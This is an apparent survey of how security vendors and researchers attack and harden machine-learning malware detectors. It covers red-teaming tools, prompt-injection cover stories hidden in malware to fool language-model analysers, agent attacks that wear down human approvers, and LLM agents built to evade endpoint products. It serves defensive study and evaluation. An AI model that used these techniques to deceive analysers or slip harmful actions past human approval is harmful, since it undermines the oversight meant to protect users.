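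Unlike Counterfit, PyRIT is under active development. The current version of Microsoft's *PyRIT*, 1.2.1, can test a model on its own or a complete application through its web interface. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced that the company had built PyRIT into Azure AI Foundry, its service for developing AI applications.

By October 2024 the team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five of these operations, none involving a security detector. In one, a tester put harmful instructions into an image, and the model followed them, although it usually refused the same request as text. In another, the team found that a video-processing service used an outdated component that could give an attacker access to internal systems. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. This is one of the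 few cases where Microsoft has published both the weakness and the fix.

The team had also concluded that simple attacks often work as well as or better than gradient-based ones, and that attacks on a whole system matter more than attacks on its model alone. Most published tests of malware detectors can be criticized on these grounds.

More recently the team has concentrated on AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks with other software. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on 12 months of attacks on deployed agents and adds seven kinds of failure to a list from April 2025. Testers most consistently exploited the point where a human approves an agent's action. For example, they wore people down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. Microsoft describes some failures as frequent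 but gives no success rates.

In May 2026 Microsoft also released RAMPART, which Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* describes as built on PyRIT. Developers write an attack as a test, and RAMPART runs it whenever they change the code. According to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026), this lets them turn a red team's finding into a permanent check. Siva Kumar and colleagues had asked for such automatic tests six years earlier. RAMPART provides them for agents, but Microsoft does not suggest that it covers malware detectors.

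### Detectors built on language models

Security products have started to use language models to examine suspicious files. VirusTotal's Code Insight summarises what code does, and Microsoft offers AI file analysis through Copilot in Defender. The model reads text taken from the file, so whoever wrote the malware can hide instructions to the model there, an attack known as prompt injection.

In 2025 the security company Check Point found a malware sample, named Skynet, that contained such instructions. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model recognised the instructions and did not follow them.

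No security vendor seems to have published a test of its own language-model detector against hidden instructions. The closest experiment is in *ALIBI*, by researchers at 78ResearchLab in Seoul. Using their own test system rather than a vendor's product, they attacked three general-purpose models that read evidence extracted from each file and returned a verdict, a confidence score and an explanation.

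Choi and colleagues added a small section to each malicious program that the computer would never execute. The section contained a false story, written in advance, that described the program as a legitimate security tool and explained its suspicious functions as normal for such a tool. It included no instructions to the model. The researchers made one attempt per file.

Before the attack, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 35 of the 50 malicious Windows programs to be malicious.

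| Attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Files changed from "malicious" to "benign", out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Direct instructions to the model | 0 |
| Cover story | 30 |
| Cover story, with a prompt telling the model to verify claims | 15 |

The cover story also changed the verdict on 16 of 40 Linux programs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 resisted better, but even when their verdicts stayed the same, they often rated the altered files as less serious or reported lower confidence. A lower rating could still help an attacker, because analysts usually look at the most serious alerts first. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the oldest of the three models, so its result may overstate the danger to an analyser that uses a newer one.

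Like the attack on Cylance's product, this one left the malicious features in the file and added benign-looking ones. Choi and colleagues also found that 10 of 39 altered files got past Windows Defender, which had detected the originals. They attribute this to the change in the files' structure, since a conventional scanner doesn't interpret narrative.

They recommend that an analyser keep facts it has verified separate from claims that the file makes about itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's red team are stricter, advising developers to assume that any language model given untrusted input can produce any output. Every file that a malware analyser reads is untrusted, so on that advice a language model's "benign" verdict should never be enough to release a file.

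## Retraining a detector on the samples that evaded it

Vendors that attack their own detectors usually recommend adversarial retraining as the repair. Neither Kaspersky nor Palo Alto Networks reported how well a retrained detector resisted a new attack. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compared four defences and found that only training on evasive samples worked at least as well on malware as on images.

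### The retraining cycle

A full cycle has six steps:

1. Attack the current detector and keep the altered files that it misses.
2. Run those files in a sandbox and discard any that no longer behave like the originals.
3. Label the remaining files as malicious and add them to the training data.
4. Retrain the detector.
5. Attack the new detector with a fresh attack, developed against it from the start.
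6. Measure the false positive rate on benign files that the detector has not seen.

Checking in a sandbox that altered files still run is slow, but Trend Micro's *Making Machine Learning Systems Robust for Security* shows why vendors shouldn't skip it. The company's researchers defined 32 possible changes to a malicious file and applied random combinations of them. About 7% of the resulting files went undetected, but only about 3% of all the files still ran, so roughly one file in 500 did both. Without the sandbox, nearly all the samples counted as evasive would have been broken programs. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly picks the lowest-scoring files and alters them further, raised the yield of working, undetected files to one in 60.

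Engineers can go through the cycle once, or generate new evasive samples throughout training. In the second case, the goal is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in P(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is a file, *y* is its correct label, and *P*(*x*) is the set of altered versions an attacker could make. *L* measures the error of the detector *f*, whose weights are θ. The attack searches for the altered version that produces the largest error, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

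In practice, no attack is guaranteed to find the worst version, and engineers have to guess which versions belong in *P*(*x*). If the attack is weak or *P*(*x*) leaves out versions that attackers can produce, the detector may remain easy to evade.

Retraining on a larger number of evasive samples doesn't always make a detector harder to fool. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), some networks became harder to fool after retraining on a few such samples, but adding more made them easier to fool again, with error rates of up to 79%. Other networks improved only with the largest batch, which had 250 samples.

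### Endgame's test on ransomware

Anderson and colleagues at Endgame trained a ransomware agent to evade the demonstration model in gym-malware. The agent produced 1,543 evasive files during its training. The researchers added these to the model's original 100,000 training files and retrained the model. They then had the same agent alter 200 ransomware files that neither the agent nor the model had seen.

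The agent's success rate fell from 12% to 8%, which would be a drop from 24 evasions to 16 if all 200 files were counted. The real counts were probably lower, because the researchers excluded any file that the model missed before alteration. Even if retraining had no effect, a gap this large would appear by chance almost one time in five, assuming the two runs are independent samples.

Reusing the old agent also made the test too easy. The agent had learned which changes worked against the old model, and the researchers had trained the new model on the results of those changes. The agent had no chance to search for new weaknesses, as a real attacker would. Random changes had evaded the old model 9% of the time on ransomware, so retraining may only have cancelled the agent's small advantage over chance. Anderson and colleagues didn't report how many benign files the retrained model flagged,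 or how well random changes or a newly trained agent evaded it.

The extra files might also have helped simply because they were ransomware. The researchers tried to allow for this by counting only files that the model had detected before they were altered. But a model trained on more ransomware may give those files higher scores, and the same changes might then fail to bring them below the threshold. Retraining a second copy of the model on 1,543 unaltered ransomware files would have shown how much of the improvement came from the evasive files.

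### Marks left by the editing tool

Anderson and colleagues also found that LIEF, the library they used to edit PE files, had left recognisable marks in the altered files, including unusual section names. The model used section names as evidence, and all the files with these marks that the researchers had added to the training data were malicious. It could therefore learn to recognise files edited with LIEF instead of disguised malware.

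A model that had learned to treat traces of LIEF as a sign of malware would do better in Endgame's test, because the agent used LIEF there too. It would do no better against an attacker who used a different editor, and it might flag harmless programs that a developer had edited with LIEF. Anderson and colleagues warned that a vendor could end up poisoning its own training data.

A vendor can test whether the retrained detector has learned to recognise the editing tool by passing benign files through the tool without making any other changes. If their scores rise, it probably has. The vendor can also make the same changes to malware with a second tool and see whether the detector still catches it. To prevent the problem, the vendor can edit benign training files as well, so that the tool's marks appear in both classes and do not help the detector tell them apart.

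The American security company CrowdStrike used training data of this balanced kind in an experiment on the public EMBER data. In CrowdStrike's *Hardening Neural Networks for Computer Security Against Adversarial Attack* (2019), every training file, benign or malicious, gets a "twin" with random text added at the end. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\lVert h(x) - h(\tilde{x}) \rVert$$

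The first term is the ordinary classification error. In the second, *h*(*x*) and *h*(*x̃*) are the network's internal representations of the file and its twin, and λ sets the penalty for any difference between them. This penalty pushes the network to ignore the added text. The resulting network caught altered malware more often than an ordinary one, but too large a penalty made it less accurate. CrowdStrike stressed that the results did not apply to its products, which use different data and features.

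CrowdStrike also had trouble with LIEF. When its researcher used the library for other kinds of changes, it failed to read some of the files it had just written. EMBER's feature extractor depends on LIEF, so it couldn't read them either. If a vendor's software skipped such files without reporting an error, the detector would never train on those changes.

### What other vendors report

CrowdStrike later described retraining its own classifiers in CrowdStrike's *Leveraging the Dark Side* (2023). ReversingLabs, which sells file-analysis software, has published a similar account.

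| Vendor | Target | Source of samples | Reported gain | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro | A machine-learning system it doesn't identify | Altered files, checked in a sandbox | No figures | No figures |
| CrowdStrike | Its own classifiers, in an experiment | Altered files that can run | Detection rate rose from 80% to 90% | Held constant, at an unstated rate |
| ReversingLabs | Its own neural network for PE files | Random changes to features | Far fewer verdicts changed by alterations (chart only) | Fewer on altered benign files (chart only) |

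CrowdStrike's software uses a separate generator for each type of file. A generator might add a megabyte of random English words to a malicious program, or sections of code from a clean one. The company can produce millions of samples this way and uses them to train its models.

The rise from 80% to 90% halves the number of missed files without flagging more benign ones, since CrowdStrike held the false positive rate constant. But the company measured it on a subset of data chosen to resemble real-world samples, and it doesn't explain how it chose them. It also reports that 19% more malware kept a high-confidence score after retraining on new evasive samples. It doesn't say whether the test files came from the same generators as the training files, or whether anyone attacked the model again after retraining. If the generators were the same, some of the gain could come from the model recognizing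 marks like those Endgame found.

Trend Micro recommends retraining a detector throughout its life but gives no results for a retrained model. It warns that training on malware that closely resembles benign files can cause false positives. For example, one malware family patches a Windows library used to look up domain names, leaving most of the original code intact. After training on infected copies, some companies' detectors began to flag clean ones. Evasive samples carry the same risk because their makers deliberately make them look benign. Trend Micro's remedy is to compare a flagged file with known legitimate versions and check who signed it.

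ESET recommends constantly updating a detector with fresh data, but its account of the 2019 evasion contest doesn't mention retraining on samples the company generated itself.

### Training on altered features

ReversingLabs changed the features of its samples directly during training instead of building altered files, because rebuilding working PE files is difficult and the published attack methods took too long. Its engineers added features that normally appear only in benign files and changed those that describe the file's headers. This took little enough computation that they could produce several altered versions of every training sample.

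ReversingLabs then tested the retrained network by making up to ten random changes to the features of each of millions of samples. The network almost never changed its verdict, and it did as well as the old one on unaltered files. ReversingLabs announced that it would use the same retraining to harden all its PE models from then on.

But the test used the same kind of random changes as the training, and training on random additions had not protected Kaspersky's network. ReversingLabs did not report attacking its retrained model with deliberately chosen changes.

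Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested whether training on altered features protects a detector against real altered files (*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, 2022). They retrained copies of their own decision-tree model on samples from different attacks, each time starting from the same 1,500 malicious files, and then attacked every copy with AIMED. This attack edits PE files and runs each one in a sandbox to make sure it still works.

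| Samples added in retraining | Altered files still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 76.25% |
| Altered features, no constraints | 76.83% |
| Altered features that obey some rules of the PE format | 75.75% |
| Working files altered by AIMED | 95.24% |

Using 6,000 altered feature lists instead of 1,500 made no difference. The feature attacks made tiny changes, mostly in different directions from AIMED's, so the model learned little about the changes it would face. A vendor might still prefer feature attacks for their speed. The unconstrained one took 0.002 seconds per sample, compared with about 45 seconds for AIMED.

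Training on altered features did work for botnet traffic, where it stopped every attempt by an attack that followed the rules of real traffic. That attack and the one used in training both relied mainly on the amount of data sent from one network port, so training against one also protected against the other.

ReversingLabs chose its changes to imitate content that an attacker could add to a file, so its method may work better than the ones that failed in this study. The company would have to attack its network with working files to find out.

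### Fresh attacks and unfamiliar ones

A retrained detector can resist new attacks well when they are of a kind it was trained on. Lucas, Pai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, trained neural networks that read a file's raw bytes. They used three attacks: one replaces instructions with equivalent ones, one moves code to another part of the file, and the Kreuk attack adds bytes that never run. After training, they ran white-box attacks on each new network, so the attacker could adapt to it.

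Training against the code-moving attack cut its success rate from 90% to 5%. The rate fell from 26% to 6% for the instruction-replacing attack and from 84% to 30% for the Kreuk attack. The researchers trained with weaker, less compute-intensive versions of some of the attacks, and this was usually enough to protect against the full versions. Training on random changes of the same types did not help.

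Training against one attack also gave some protection against the others, reducing their success by as much as 65%. Training on all three together worked best, making the network nearly as resistant to each attack as the best network trained for that attack. A vendor that trains against only one attack can't assume that it is protected against the rest.

This kind of training takes a lot of computation. Replacing instructions took an average of 74 minutes per file before the researchers sped it up, and they still needed more than 140 programs working in parallel on 13 servers. A method that needed less computation changed the most influential bytes without trying to keep the file working. It gave some protection against all three attacks, but *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* describes it as far less effective.

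*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) reported even better results with a model that reads sandbox reports, which list what a program did when it ran. The team included a researcher from Gen Digital, which owns Norton and Avast. The model was part of a commercial antivirus product, but the researchers trained it on their own collection of 26,200 programs and tested it outside the product.

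Like Endgame, they trained an agent to attack the model. The agent could add entries to a report, such as files that the program had opened, and replace most kinds of entries, but it couldn't remove any. They attacked and retrained the model 15 times. At the end, they trained a new agent from scratch and tested it on reports they had held back.

| Training | Attack success, up to 1,000 changes | Attack success, up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered reports |
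|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| With gradient-based samples | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| With the agent's samples | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

Their results also show that testing only with old samples would have made the model look safe too early. Throughout the 15 rounds, the retrained model recognised nearly all the held-back samples made by the latest agent, but the agent kept adapting and finding ways past the model for several rounds.

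The model's near-perfect resistance was tested only against the changes the agent was allowed to make. These didn't include removing suspicious behaviour, which someone who rewrote the malware could do. The researchers altered the reports instead of the programs because running every altered program would have taken about seven years, compared with 45 hours for the reports. They confirmed on a handful of programs that such changes were possible. All the malware came from three families, and an accuracy of 99.1% doesn't show how the model would perform at the very low false positive rate a product needs.

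Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also warn that training against one attack can make a model weaker against others. They advise vendors to work out which changes attackers can really make to a program and to train on all of them and no others.

### Larger changes than the detector trained on

Google tried retraining Magika, a part of Gmail's malware defences, in this way and rejected the approach. Magika is a neural network that identifies an attachment's file type so that Gmail can send it to the right malware scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. Gmail was using the same version that Google had made public, so anyone could prepare the attack offline. In one test, the researchers also removed a malicious PDF's file extension and got the file through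 Gmail to their own account.

To repair Magika, the researchers trained private versions on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 changed bytes. Each version resisted attacks up to roughly the size it had trained on, but larger attacks succeeded almost every time. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% with 10-byte training and to below 90% with 15-byte training. The researchers considered even a small drop unacceptable for a service with so many users. They also noted that an attacker could train copies in the same way and use them to prepare new attacks.

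A test at a single attack strength would have hidden this weakness. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, a comparison of 30 Windows malware detectors, therefore measure the detection rate as the attacker makes larger and larger changes. Their robustness score is the average height of the resulting curve:

$$R(f) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} DR_\varepsilon(f)\, d\varepsilon$$

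Here ε is the number of bytes the attacker may change or insert, and *DR*ε is the share of altered malware that the detector still catches. A detector that catches 95% of files with up to 10 changed bytes and none with more would score 95% in a test at 10 bytes, but only 19% when its detection rate is averaged over the curve from 0 to 50 bytes. In the comparison, detectors using features chosen by experts generally held up better than neural networks that read raw bytes. The choice of features, and not only the training data, can therefore matter, as it does for monotonic models.

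Instead of retraining, Google made the private version of Magika process its input differently from the public one, by scrambling the bytes with a secret key before they reach the network. The scrambling uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally takes ten or more. The network can still learn from the scrambled bytes, but an attacker without the key can't easily build a copy that makes the same mistakes. Attacks that used 512 copies trained on other keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded only about 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail. An attacker who obtained both the key and the private model could still attack it directly.

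## How in-house results compare with outside tests

Most vendors' reports describe an attack on one model, often a stand-in, so customers can't use them to work out how often altered malware would get past the whole product. Outside researchers have installed commercial products and tested them directly. They got between about 11% and 90% of malicious files past them, depending on the product and the method.

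### Tests of installed products

The newest of these tests covers seven commercial endpoint products, which combine a file scanner with sensors that monitor running programs, memory and network connections. In *Mutate to Bypass*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built AutoBypass, a system of several language-model agents. One agent chooses among publicly documented evasion techniques, others write and compile a program that carries a malicious payload, and another runs the program on a machine protected by the product. If the product raises an alert, that last agent works out the likely cause and the system tries again.

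AutoBypass got past all seven products. Its highest success rates were 90% against Windows Defender and 86.7% against Trend Micro's antivirus. An attempt counted as a success only if the payload finished running and the product neither blocked it nor raised a high-confidence alert. This rules out broken files, which could count as successes in many in-house tests.

These are peak rates, so typical results were lower. They also appear to come from batches of 30 programs, and if so, the true rate against Defender could be from about 75% to nearly 100%. The researchers assumed that the attacker could already run programs on the machine as an ordinary user. Four security experts had reviewed the code samples that AutoBypass drew on.

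The attack depended more on public knowledge than on a powerful model. Small, freely available language models succeeded 27% to 53% of the time on their own, and 43% to 83% of the time when they had access to the techniques and detection rules the researchers had collected.

In Microsoft's own stress test of Defender in 2018, Parikh's team added ten random classifiers to the ensemble, and its detection rate fell by only a third of a percentage point. This is compatible with Yuan and colleagues' result, because Microsoft disturbed some of the ensemble's inputs, while Yuan and colleagues wrote new programs to get past every layer of the current product. But a customer who had read only Microsoft's figures would have expected Defender to be much harder to evade.

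An earlier outside test is closer to the vendors' experiments because it altered existing malware. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces MalGuise, a tool that rearranges a program's instructions without changing what the program does. It searches for an arrangement that the detector labels harmless, and it can do this using only the detector's verdicts. The researchers tried it with 1,000 malicious files on five antivirus products installed on a separate machine. For each product, the table gives the share of originally detected files that it missed after they were altered. The tuned version used only the kinds of changes that had succeeded most often.

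| Product | MalGuise | MalGuise, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender ATP | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| McAfee | 48.8% | 52.5% |
| Comodo | 36.0% | 36.4% |
| ClamAV | 31.9% | 32.3% |
| Kaspersky | 11.3% | 13.4% |

Some of these files may no longer have worked. Ling and colleagues compared altered files with the originals in a sandbox and found that over 91% behaved the same, but they tested files that had evaded three academic detectors, not the five products. If 91% of the files here also behaved the same, the 75% for Microsoft would fall to about 68%.

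Kaspersky's own gradient attack removed about 89% of its stand-in network's detections, whereas Ling and colleagues' MalGuise attack got only 11% to 13% of files past Kaspersky's product. This fits Kaspersky's claim that the product's other layers catch what one network misses, but it doesn't prove the claim, because the attacks were different and Kaspersky's researchers knew far more about their target. Ling and colleagues also seem to have scanned the files without running them on the protected machine, so the layers that monitor behaviour may have played no part. They note that MalGuise doesn't change how a program runs, so it shouldn't affect a detector that watches the program run.

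The in-house reports can mislead in either direction. Compared with the outside test, Kaspersky's report understated its protection and Microsoft's overstated it.

### What a VirusTotal count measures

Installing products and testing them one by one is slow, so many researchers upload their altered files to VirusTotal instead. In *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate*, Kozák and Jureček (2023) used VirusTotal to test nine leading antivirus products. They altered 2,000 malicious files with five tools, first singly and then in pairs, where the second tool altered the files the first had failed to hide. The best pair evaded the nine products 15.9% of the time on average. The highest evasion rate for each product ranged from 3.48% to 44.8%. The most successful single tool made its changes at random, much as in Endgame's experiments. Kozák and Jureček didn't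 check whether the altered files still worked.

In Košťál and Jureček's larger experiment, most of the leading products performed well, but some engines on VirusTotal fairly consistently missed files altered by most of the tools. Tools that had succeeded against the public EMBER model did poorly against the leading products, while tools aimed at other models generally did better.

Such differences make a simple count of engines hard to interpret. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, altered one sample of the Petya ransomware, and the number of engines that flagged it fell from 59 to 40. They concluded that the attack had evaded 19 commercial products. But a customer normally has one product, and the count doesn't show whether it is among the 19. If the 19 were all minor engines, the drop wouldn't affect most customers.

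The count doesn't measure the installed product, because vendors may configure their engines differently on VirusTotal. Košťál and Jureček give the example of an engine running without the cloud service that would examine a file's behaviour. Ling and colleagues avoided VirusTotal because it strongly advises against using its engines for comparisons.

The count also doesn't measure machine-learning models alone, because an engine returns one verdict, which may come from a signature, a hand-written rule or a model. As with Endgame's counts, a drop may mean only that the alteration stopped a signature from matching or stopped the malware from working.

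### What outsiders and insiders can see

An outsider with an installed product can test whether working malware gets past it. In-house tests often don't show this because they change only the model's input features, not the malware itself. In *URET*, a paper from IBM Research, Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that retraining a model on altered features also gave it little protection against realistic attacks. Its accuracy on realistic altered inputs rose only from 19% to 29%, while its accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 92% to 82%.

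Outsiders can also check whether an old weakness has survived a redesign. Miao et al. (2023) tested the new generation of Google's phishing-page detector, in which a page must get past two classifiers. A technique that earlier researchers had used against the old version still fooled one of the classifiers.

Outsiders usually can't tell why a product missed something. Endpoint products typically report a generic threat without giving the cause, so AutoBypass had to infer it by comparing the time of each alert with what the program was doing then. The vendor's researchers can look up which component raised the alert and what score each model gave. They can also attack the production model directly, test it on its training data, and use telemetry to see whether similar files are reaching customers. Kaspersky could trace its network's mistakes to particular strings, and Microsoft could recognise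 fake telemetry by comparing it with real reports, neither of which an outside test could have done.

Google's work on Magika, Gmail's file-type model, combined the in-house and outside views. Nasr and colleagues got 1,130 test files from the model's developers and permission from the Gmail team to attack the live service. This let them measure the model's errors in detail and send a real malicious attachment through Gmail to see what happened.

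### The dispute over gradient attacks

Kaspersky and Google both used gradients to attack their models. Some researchers doubt that such experiments reveal much about real attackers, who can use methods that take less effort. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for this view. Hyrum Anderson had earlier co-written Endgame's gym-malware, and others on the team worked at Meta and Norton.

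*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* reports that a search of a public database of AI incidents found none that involved gradients or inputs crafted to fool a model. A security company then gave the research team data from the phishing detector it ran for customers. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 samples, which human experts had to sort. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the team found tricks known for decades. The project's website has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

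Their second argument is that an attacker has to beat a whole system, not just one model. Facebook filters spam through several layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that depend on sending many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. An attacker who could fool the deep learning model perfectly would still have to get past the earlier layers.

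The third argument is that researchers usually measure an attack by its number of queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. In the 2021 phishing contest, Kaspersky's winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but was the last to submit its solution. The third-placed team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing and web pages. A criminal who values speed might prefer the third-placed team's approach.

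*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same view to systems that look for intruders in network traffic. It argues that attackers can't see a deployed model's gradients and that such systems don't answer queries from outsiders. Changes that need no knowledge of the model are easier to make.

Nasr and colleagues quote the slogan about real attackers and respond with the example of Gmail. Running every advanced scanner on every attachment would take too long, so Gmail uses Magika to identify file types and choose which scanners to run. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the PDF scanner may never examine it, however good that scanner is. A gradient attack can efficiently cause this mistake, and the attackers didn't have to steal the model because it was public.

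Someone who shares Apruzzese's view could reply that the attack on Gmail depended on much more than fooling Magika. The researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed. They also had to fool older file-type checks, and they removed the file's extension because Gmail appeared to send anything ending in ".pdf" straight to the PDF scanner. The recipient then had to open a file without an extension, which worked on Ubuntu but might not on other systems. The researchers report one success and no success rate for Gmail as a whole. A criminal with a PDF that most scanners miss might find an easier way to deliver it.

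The evidence that real attackers don't compute gradients also has gaps. The 9,000 phishing samples were those the detector classified with low confidence, so they would not include a gradient attack that had made it classify a page as harmless with high confidence. An incident database includes only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, and a victim who finds malware rarely learns how its author prepared the file. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this on their last slide about whether real attackers compute gradients, where they write, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

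Keeping a model private makes gradient attacks harder, but an outsider with enough data and computing power can still carry one out by training copies of the model and using their gradients. When Nasr and colleagues imitated an attacker who had trained one copy of Magika, changing 10 bytes fooled a separately trained target 35% of the time, compared with 90% when the attacker had the target itself. With more copies, the success rate approached that of the direct attack. Google's secret-key defence later made copies much less useful.

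Both groups want researchers to test complete systems, and both judge a defence by how much harder it makes an attack. They differ mainly on how often a single model's mistake is enough for an attack to succeed, which depends on the product. At Facebook, other layers of defence come before the deep-learning model. In Gmail, Magika could send a file past the scanner that would have caught it, and in Cylance's product one model could override another. Most published vendor reports on a single model leave out which of these arrangements it belongs to, although including this would make them much more useful.

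### What vendors choose to publish

The vendor decides whether a test of its product becomes public. Nasr and colleagues published with the affected team's full approval, after Google had deployed its repair. They kept the attack code private so that criminals couldn't use it, and they couldn't share the training data because it belonged to the company. These precautions are sensible, but a product team that can approve a paper can presumably also refuse, and customers can't know how many tests have gone unpublished for that reason.

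Unusually, Google's paper gives figures from before and after a change to a live service. The attack's success rate against Magika fell from 90% to about 20%, even though the attacker in the second test could change more bytes. The comparison is fair for an outsider, who could download the first model but not the second, but it doesn't show that the new model is harder to fool for someone who has obtained it. Both figures measure how often Magika misidentified a file's type, and the paper doesn't report how much more malware Gmail stopped as a result of the change.

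Other vendors have published less. Palo Alto Networks gave no starting rate for the detector it retrained, CrowdStrike's before-and-after rates came from an experiment, and Microsoft didn't report how often attackers had evaded Defender before it added monotonic models. Kaspersky partly broke the pattern of publishing only good news by describing a serious weakness that it couldn't fully repair, though the weakness was in a stand-in for its detector.

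Outside researchers select their results too. An attack that works is easier to publish than one that fails, and abstracts tend to give the highest rate. MalGuise's "up to 74.97%" is its best result against the weakest of five products, and it failed nearly nine times in ten against Kaspersky's. Kozák and Jureček withheld the names of the products they tested, as did Košťál and Jureček. This prevents misuse and unfair rankings, but customers can't look up their own product.

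It is also hard for anyone else to check the results. Ling and colleagues share their code only with verified academic researchers. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that only half had released their code. Only three gave a cost in dollars. They want companies to offer rewards for reported weaknesses, make it easier for researchers to work with them, and publish outlines of how their systems fit together. Even an outline alone would help readers judge whether a weakness in one model was likely to affect customers.

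### What testing laboratories could add

Independent laboratories such as AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives compare antivirus products, and researchers use their ratings to choose targets. A high rating doesn't guarantee resistance to altered malware. Kozák and Jureček chose their nine products from AV-Comparatives' best-rated programs of 2022, but the products differed widely in how many altered files they missed on VirusTotal. The installed versions may have differed less than the versions on VirusTotal.

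Ling and colleagues suggest that laboratories like AV-TEST use MalGuise in their assessments. *Evaluating Endpoint Detection Robustness Against Genetic Algorithm Driven Code Transformations* (2026) describes ShellForge, a framework that could also serve as a basis for such tests. Its developers list standard test collections and methods for measuring robustness as future work.

A laboratory could test every product with the same altered files or attack each product separately. Using the same files would make the comparison simple, but it would favour products unlike the detector used to prepare them. Separate attacks would come closer to what a determined attacker does, but the results would depend on how much time the laboratory spent on each product. With either method, the laboratory would have to run every altered file to confirm that it still worked, and count false alarms so that a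 vendor couldn't do well by flagging everything unusual. It would also have to change the tool it used to alter files between tests, because vendors might train on that tool's output once they knew which one it was.

Customers comparing products can treat a laboratory's certificate as evidence that a detector resists evasion only if the lab's published method includes malware altered to evade detection.
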